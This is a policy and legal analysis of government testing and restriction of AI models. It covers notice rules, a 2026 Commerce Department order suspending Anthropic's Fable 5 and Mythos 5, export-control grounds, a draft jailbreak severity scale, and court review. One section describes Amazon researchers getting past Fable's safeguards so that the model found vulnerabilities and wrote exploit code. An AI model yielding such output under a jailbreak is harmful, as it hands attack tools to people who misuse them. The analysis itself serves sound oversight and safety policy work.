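Consumer groups have complained for years that section 6(b) keeps people from learning about dangerous products. Their best-known example is Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined baby sleeper. In 2018 the CPSC warned about deaths in such sleepers without naming a brand. The next year it accidentally sent *Consumer Reports* data that identified manufacturers, without first giving those manufacturers the notice that section 6(b) requires. The magazine used the data to link the Rock 'n Play to at least 32 deaths, and Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of the sleepers four days later.

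Another part of section 6(b) probably does more harm than the 15-day notice period, which cannot by itself explain such a long silence. Companies must report dangerous defects to the CPSC, but the agency generally cannot publish those reports unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement, gets the company's consent or formally finds that public health and safety requires publication. This gives a company something close to a veto, and an agency with few lawyers may prefer issuing a vague warning to a legal fight. H.R. 9363's ban on publishing a developer's information without the developer's consent could have the same effect on AI testing.

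Notice also creates problems particular to AI. A developer could use the time to change the model and then dismiss the report as out of date. That would be a good outcome if the change fixed the problem, as long as the report named the version the centre tested. Staff at a listed company could also trade on the news. CAISI's report put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion, so a leaked draft could be worth a lot of money. The centre should tell as few people as possible and make them promise to keep the result secret until publication.

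The usual response to complaints about delay is to shorten the deadlines. In 2008 Congress cut the CPSC's main notice period from 30 days to 15 and a second period from 10 to five. AI testers could go further and allow five working days, because the developer already knows its model. The centre would publish on the sixth day whether or not it had a reply, and would print any short response next to the finding. It would have to consider factual objections but would not have to negotiate the wording. A page limit on responses would prevent a repeat of the 1,425 comments on HBOS.

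Some warnings can't wait five days. If testers find that a model already in use is helping criminals break into hospitals, they should warn the hospitals immediately and let the developer reply afterwards. The law should name the official who can make this exception. One issue in the Southern District of Texas' *Relco, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1975) was whether the commission could delegate its power to waive the notice period. The official should also have to state the reason in writing, because an agency under pressure will be tempted to call warnings urgent when they aren't.

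An urgent warning can be wrong, as in the green beans case, but there are ways to limit the damage. The FDA could have said more prominently that it was relying on a single positive test. In the AI example, the centre could have issued a general warning on the first day about hidden instructions in emails, and held back the score until the developer had checked the settings. Hospitals would have been just as safe, and the buyer would not have had a wrong score to act on.

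### The cancelled contract

None of the three procedures would restore the developer's $4 million contract. Courts seldom review published reports, and the federal government is generally immune from claims over false statements by its staff. Gellhorn proposed changing the Federal Tort Claims Act, the law on suing the government for injuries, so that victims of unfair publicity could get compensation.

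Without such a change, compensation depends on political influence. In 1959 Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Americans not to buy cranberries from Washington and Oregon because they might contain a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. He would not say that cranberries from elsewhere were safe, and nearly the whole crop went unsold that Thanksgiving, although officials later cleared 99% of it. The growers had powerful supporters in Congress and received about $9 million, but a small AI company could not count on such support.

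H.R. 9363 would give the American centre $20 million a year, and compensating one claim like the developer's would use up a fifth of that. Testers who feared such claims might also stop publishing unfavourable results. If Congress wanted to compensate companies, it should pay from a separate fund and only when testers had been careless.

Helping the buyer reconsider would be cheaper. Government buyers could suspend a purchase instead of cancelling it while the developer contests a result. NIST's guidelines already allow the agency to correct a mistake by letter or telephone as well as on its website. The centre could write to the hospital group on the day it found the error, and if the group had not yet signed with another supplier, the developer might still win the contract back.

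## From a finding to a restriction: the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

An order restricting a model can harm its developer more than a bad test result, because the developer can lose all of its customers, not just the few a bad result may drive away. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, nobody could use either model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

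### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair software flaws.

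According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. The statement says none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. The source for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) claimed only that officials knew the launch date and did not object.

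The evidence that led to the order came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios.

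Accounts of the next day, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national could have access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

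### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried on the exploit, at least eight, reproduced it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

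If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own defence, and its accounts changed. On 12 June it described a demonstration that found minor, previously known flaws, and did not mention exploit code. After the models returned, it published a list of uses that Fable should block, which includes exploit development. At least one output in Amazon's report therefore seems to be something Fable was supposed to refuse. Officials had reason to call that a failure of the safeguards, but the failure was dangerous only if other models could not do the same.

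It is hard to find a government test behind the order. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. In July he told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI does not seem to have published its own account. Officials may have relied on other testers, since *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) mentions concerns from reviewers at the NSA.

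A jailbreak of Fable also does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design, but an older dispute over access to Mythos might. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If the partner list was the real concern, a letter about the doubtful partners would have addressed it.

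### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes some sense because the government knew who would be using it, whereas Fable was open to the public.

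Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Baran, Anthropic had also promised the government that it would detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on release protocols for current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restrict the models again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

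The classifier dealt with the jailbreak, but the promises go much further and give officials a role in future launches. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it publishes a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The licence requirement applies immediately. Kessler testified that such a letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review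 ordinary licence applications.

One ground for the order was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section helps the government's case because it expressly allows the department to impose these controls by informing a single company. But it applies to technologies that agencies have already identified through a process with public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

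The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the section against every foreign person in the world. The government would have to argue that it had to bar all foreign users because nobody could tell innocent ones, such as a British hospital, from dangerous ones.

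Both grounds also depend on there being an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on a server and only an answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

| What the control covers | Whom it would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
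| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get information needed for controlled items, such as hacking tools | Lutnick's letter did not identify any such answers or items |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

The letter seemed to claim control over any use, and that claim has the weakest support. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

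For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only Fable's answers, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology is not a release.

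The Commerce Department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. However, the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The critics therefore have the better argument about ordinary use, but their case is weaker for the model's weights and for answers that amount to attack tools.

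### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X. He said that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Sources told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". Officials had also made clear that the launch would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The executive order was then ten days old, and its testing framework did not yet exist.

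A company's attitude helps officials predict whether it will fix a problem voluntarily, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the problem is. Actual misuse would have been a better reason for the order. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

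The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes a more general case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If a jailbreak might give foreign users dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is sensible when the harm would be irreversible, but someone must then settle the merits, and no rule set a deadline for the Commerce Department to do so.

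Anthropic replied that the same standard would stop every company from launching new models, because no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Months earlier, Sacks had accused the company of seeking regulation for its own advantage, but the kind of statute Anthropic described would also have let the government stop Fable if the evidence was good enough.

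Some opponents of formal licensing thought the informal version was worse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) considers the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines a bad model for AI, but says that the agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, use powers that Congress defined, and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed. Kessler gave this view some support when he told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary pathway.

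Formal licensing would probably be slower than negotiation. Anthropic had both models available again within three weeks, while drug approvals usually take many months. A company that launches several models a year might well prefer a quick negotiation if officials like the company. Anthropic could not count on their goodwill, because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk.

### Stated evidence

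Safeguards for emergency restrictions have to work both when the danger is doubtful, as it was in June, and when it is real, as it would be if criminals were using a universal jailbreak for a public model to break into banks. A good safeguard would have helped Anthropic and its users in June, but it would not delay a shutdown during such an attack.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Because Amazon had already told Anthropic about its findings, the company might have learned little from a written statement.

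A written finding could have made more difference inside the government. An official who has to write that a jailbreak gives attackers an ability they cannot get elsewhere will want someone to check the claim. CAISI could probably have run Amazon's prompts on other public models within a day. If its results had matched Anthropic's, the order would have been very hard to justify.

Writing down the evidence would take little time in the bank case. Officials could put one paragraph in the order and send the technical record within 48 hours. Any secret intelligence would go only to company staff with security clearances.

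### A published standard

No public rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the threshold set by Mythos, although Jassy had told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models were a concern.

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, have since begun work on a scale for rating jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The draft has four measures:

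- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find it

If a jailbreak scores zero on the first measure, the scoring stops and it gets CJS-0. Amazon's jailbreak would get that rating if Anthropic's tests are right, and a much higher one if it unlocked abilities that only Mythos has. The scale would therefore have reduced most of the dispute to whether other available tools can do the same thing, which testers could answer.

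The companies subject to the scale are writing it, and it rates each jailbreak against what other tools and models can already do, so ratings can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that let a model discover the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021 it would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for a single old flaw, but across the industry, one careless model release could lower the rating of every similar jailbreak that followed. A government standard would also need a fixed limit, such as working attacks on power grids, that applies regardless of what other models can do.

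Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical parameters that concern it in an existing export-control category for newly controlled items. Officials would then have a standard ready before an emergency and could apply it to the bank case in minutes. A standard, together with written evidence, might well have prevented the June order.

### Proportionality

Even if officials were right about the jailbreak, they had narrower options. They could have:

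- left Mythos 5 with the partners they had already approved
- exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem
- asked Anthropic to send every request that resembled security work to Opus 4.8 until it had a better classifier

Lutnick's letter of 26 June granted the exemptions for employees and approved partners, which did not obviously require two weeks of talks. Sending more requests to Opus 4.8 would have annoyed programmers but kept Fable running for everyone else. A duty to consider such options would probably have prevented the worldwide shutdown. Officials would at least have learned that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones.

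In the bank case, a narrow measure might fail because a universal jailbreak could get past it. The law could let officials shut down the whole model first, then require them to narrow the order within a few days. Asking the developer's engineers what they can switch off, and how fast, would take only a short call.

### Notice

Two days' notice would have given CAISI and Anthropic time to compare Fable with other models, but notice alone might have changed nothing. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and had already refused to withdraw the model, so it needed both more time to object and someone who could weigh its objection.

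Of the safeguards, notice would also do the most harm in the bank case, because each hour of warning would give the criminals another hour. The EU's rule for urgent measures, which requires a hearing as soon as possible afterwards, suits such a case better. A fixed deadline of perhaps three working days would prevent the hearing from being delayed for weeks.

### A route to reinstatement

Anthropic could apply for licences under the June letter, but individual licences are poorly suited to a product with hundreds of millions of users. The four House members asked Lutnick what criteria would lead the department to lift the requirement, who would decide and how long it would take. If the criterion was that nobody could jailbreak the model, the order amounted to a permanent ban.

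An order could instead name the defect and the test a repair must pass, such as blocking the reported technique in 99% of CAISI's attempts. It could also expire after seven days unless a named official renewed it with written reasons. Under that rule, the June order would have expired on 19 June, 11 days before Lutnick withdrew it. The Commerce Department could have renewed it, but it would first have had time to test Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same.

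Neither rule would delay the initial shutdown in the bank case. With an expiry date, an order could lapse while the danger continues, so renewal has to be quick when the evidence is good. The same limits should apply if the department uses its reserved power to restrict the models again. The law firm Spencer Fane calls the June settlement a ceasefire in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

### Protection for downstream users

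Anthropic's customers had no warning and no part in the talks. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable. Read literally, the order also barred UK AISI, which had helped test the model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's other models remained available, which limited the harm.

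The law could require a short public notice of any shutdown and the general reason for it, and ask developers to prepare an older model as a replacement. It could also give hospitals, infrastructure operators and approved security teams temporary permission to keep using the restricted model. In June, these measures could have kept Mythos running for the people who were using it to repair software, though they would not have prevented the order.

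If criminals were attacking the banks' networks, the banks' security teams would need that permission even more, since they could use the model to find vulnerabilities before the criminals did. Giving all other users a few days to adjust would then be a mistake, because the criminals would be among them.

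## Appeals and court review

American courts rarely review a government report that has no legal effect, however much damage it does. They do review orders that restrict a company, but they give officials a lot of leeway on national security. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual grounds for challenge.

### Published reports

A company that challenges a federal agency usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions. It normally has to show that the agency's action is final. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), this means that the agency has finished making its decision, and that the decision settles someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences.

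In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency published a report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans. The tobacco industry sued, and in 1998 a trial judge struck down much of the report, finding that the agency had shut the industry out of the process and departed from its own scientific methods. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco v. EPA* (2002), an appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the science was sound, because the report didn't require anyone to act. Cities and employers had banned smoking after reading it, but the court reasoned that if pressure on third parties were enough to justify a lawsuit, people could sue over almost anything the government published.

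CAISI's reports on DeepSeek are probably not final agency actions that the company could challenge in court, because a customer who reads one and cancels a contract has made a free choice.

The Information Quality Act does not fill this gap. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a trade group wanted the data behind the government's claim that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. The same appeals court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information, so the group had no injury to sue over. If NIST refused a developer's request for correction and the developer sued, a court would probably dismiss the case for the same reason.

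Courts can review a technical finding if the next official has little freedom to ignore it. *Bennett* concerned a scientific opinion about how an irrigation project affected two endangered fish. The opinion was formally advisory, but an agency that disregarded it risked penalties, so the Supreme Court let ranchers and irrigation districts challenge it. If a purchasing rule barred every model that failed a government test, a developer could argue that courts could review the test result for the same reason. A company that lost a federal contract over a test result could also protest to the Government Accountability Office, which normally decides within 100 days.

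### Reputation and due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to reply. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a good reputation alone is not liberty or property that the Constitution protects. Police in Louisville had sent some 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had been arrested but never convicted.

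A company therefore has to show "stigma-plus", meaning damage to its reputation plus something more. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) describes two ways to do this. The company can show that the government also took away a benefit the company had a legal right to, or that the stigma is so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade.

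The Pentagon put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which federal law bars from certain contracts and grants. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The government argued that a warning would help companies hide their ties to Beijing. The court saw no particular reason to expect this of a publicly traded company that the Pentagon had already listed once. It also refused to treat the omission as harmless just because Hesai had not shown what it would have said in reply.

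A report that calls a model insecure is like the shoplifting flyer, but a list that automatically disqualifies the model's developer from government work is like Hesai's case. Congress could therefore give developers a right to reply unintentionally, by attaching a legal consequence to a test result. The right may not cover a foreign developer with no property or business in the United States.

### Export controls and Legion's lawsuit

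The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the APA, including its provisions on court review. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a judge to overturn the June order solely on the ground that the department had ignored evidence that other models could do the same as Fable.

A company can still claim that the department exceeded its authority, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing maker argued that the department had no power to restrict it over alleged human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt. The argument that using a model remotely is not an export would be strong in an ordinary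 APA case. But if a company can claim only that the department exceeded its authority, a judge could agree that the department had probably misread the law and still uphold the order because the mistake was not extreme enough.

On constitutional grounds, Anthropic could also have argued that it lost the right to serve lawful customers without seeing written evidence or having a proper chance to reply. The government would have answered that the danger was urgent, and a court would have had to examine what officials knew on 12 June.

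No court reviewed the government's action, because Anthropic negotiated and the lawsuit came from one of its customers. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and accused the government of exceeding its powers under the export-control statute. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

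The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue to challenge his place on the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. The Commerce Department had expressly kept the right to restrict Anthropic's models again. But as a customer, Legion would have faced a second problem. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew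 the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. The government could have argued that the order also affected Legion only indirectly. Legion's best reply would have been that the order explicitly covered foreign nationals, who included its Canadian developers.

### Anthropic's supply-chain-risk cases

The fullest court record on a restriction of an AI company comes from a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude, the company's AI model, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain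 risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two statutes, which send challenges to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | Federal trial court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
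| Request to suspend the designation | Granted after 17 days | Refused after 30 days |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, after 171 days | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, after 200 days |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memorandum as the government's entire rationale. The government's main concern was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first, the government stopped defending that claim.

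Lin held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. A reply from the company in February could have corrected the mistake about remote access within days. The only claim Anthropic lost completely was that the president had exceeded his powers.

Lin also decided that a social media post can be a final agency action. Hegseth had written that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, "effective immediately". The government conceded that no statute allowed this and suggested that Hegseth could not have meant it literally. Lin replied that a firm order from the head of a department has consequences even if the department skipped the required steps. Other courts do not have to follow this ruling, but it would help a developer that received a blunt order by telephone or on X. It would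 help less with a polite request, such as the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

The D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority held that the 2018 Act covers "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The Pentagon therefore did not have to show hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law for deceptive saboteurs, and that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it can and will enforce limits that the Pentagon dislikes. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, shares that concern. If Henderson is right about the effect, a government test showing that a model refuses some lawful military requests could become evidence against its developer.

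The Pentagon's supporters think Lin gave too little weight to the military's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from all business with the company. Thayer agrees with Lin that officials cannot end court review just by invoking national security.

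The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the judges to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges do not seem to have decided by early December.

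An earlier case shows that a company can win quickly when the evidence against it is thin. In January 2021 the Pentagon labelled the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi a Communist Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The evidence included Xiaomi's spending on 5G and AI, and an award to its founder for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award, including makers of infant formula. He suspended the designation 42 days after Xiaomi sued, and the Pentagon dropped it in May. But Xiaomi won under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so a company facing an export-control order could not make the same argument.

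### Classified evidence

American judges can read classified evidence in private, without the company or its lawyers present. In cases about terrorism lists, the D.C. Circuit has let the government rely on classified evidence as long as it discloses the unclassified evidence. Another appeals court went further in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), holding that officials should try to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance.

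A summary helps only if it is specific enough for the developer to answer, and Lutnick's June letter was not. For a classified NSA assessment, a summary could identify the model version, the type of task, the settings and the number of runs without revealing the test network or the threshold. The developer could then at least tell whether the testers had the right model.

Officials write these summaries, so they may leave out whatever weakens their case. A judge can compare the summary with the full record but may not notice a technical flaw that an engineer would spot. British courts partly address this with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded party but normally cannot communicate with that party after reading the secret material. In a dispute over an AI model, the advocate would also need a security-cleared engineer.

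Secrecy can prevent court review altogether. The military procurement law that Hegseth used bars review "in any Federal court" if the Pentagon limits what it discloses about a decision. Lawfare argues that the bar may protect only the choice to withhold information, not the designation itself. The bar did not matter in Anthropic's case because the government filed its whole record publicly. That record contained no secrets that would have prevented officials from telling the company about their concerns in advance.

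### Review by the EU courts

A provider has two months to challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The provider can argue that the Commission's evidence was wrong, an argument the American export statute largely prevents. The EU courts give the Commission some leeway on complex technical questions, but since *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005) they have also checked whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion. A provider could use this standard to challenge a test that ran the wrong version of its model.

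A critical evaluation by the EU's AI Office would probably be as hard to overturn as the report on second-hand smoke, because the EU courts annul only measures with legal effects. But unlike the American government, the EU can owe damages for careless publicity. In *Franchet and Byk v. Commission* (2008), two officials received €56,000, partly because investigators had leaked accusations against them.

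Customers have more difficulty challenging a decision, because a company that did not receive the decision must usually show that it is directly and individually affected. A European firm in Legion's position would probably fail this test because it would be one of thousands of users.

The EU courts limit the use of secret evidence. In *Commission v. Kadi* (2013), Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged his place on a terrorism sanctions list. The Court of Justice held that judges must be able to check the reasons for a listing. It also held that if the authorities withhold evidence, judges must decide the case on what has been disclosed. Kadi won because the disclosed material did not support the accusations.

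EU court cases often take more than a year. The president of the General Court can suspend a decision much sooner, but financial loss rarely justifies suspension unless it threatens the company's survival, which a large AI developer would find hard to show.

### Faster appeals

A frontier model may be out of date by the time a court rules on it. Lin's first order, after 17 days, shows that a judge can act within the length of a 30-day review. But the D.C. Circuit took 200 days even though it had agreed to expedite the case. It had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Even a developer with plenty of money may therefore remain subject to a wrong order for months.

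The easiest improvement is to require written reasons. De Mooy proposes giving the developer an explanation of the decision, the evidence and the standard officials applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. Officials should have to write this explanation when they make the decision. The Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, and Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received Hegseth's written determination on 19 March, ten days after suing.

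A developer also needs a decision before it can appeal, and the 30-day review can end without one. A rule could let the developer demand a written decision within three working days, so that officials could not avoid an appeal by staying silent.

De Mooy also proposes an appeal to another government authority. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggests that the choice of authority matters. On 17 April, the company asked the department to withdraw the designation, and in early June the department reaffirmed its decision. Export rules allow some appeals to the head of BIS, but in June that was Jeffrey Kessler, who would have had to overrule a letter signed by his superior and who later defended the order to Congress. It would be better to appeal to a panel of security-cleared engineers and lawyers from outside the department, none of whom had worked on the test or the decision. They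 could rerun a disputed test within days. Few people have both the skills and the clearance, so the government would have to recruit the panel before it was needed.

Congress could let officials restrict a model immediately but make the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Temporary restraining orders in ordinary lawsuits work on a similar timetable. The judge would only have to decide whether the evidence reasonably supported the restriction, not how dangerous the model was. The judge should also be able to add a few days, because otherwise the order could lapse before a busy court ruled, and a dangerous model could return. Congress would also have to set the standard of review, because a fast hearing achieves little if the judge defers to the official who signed the order.

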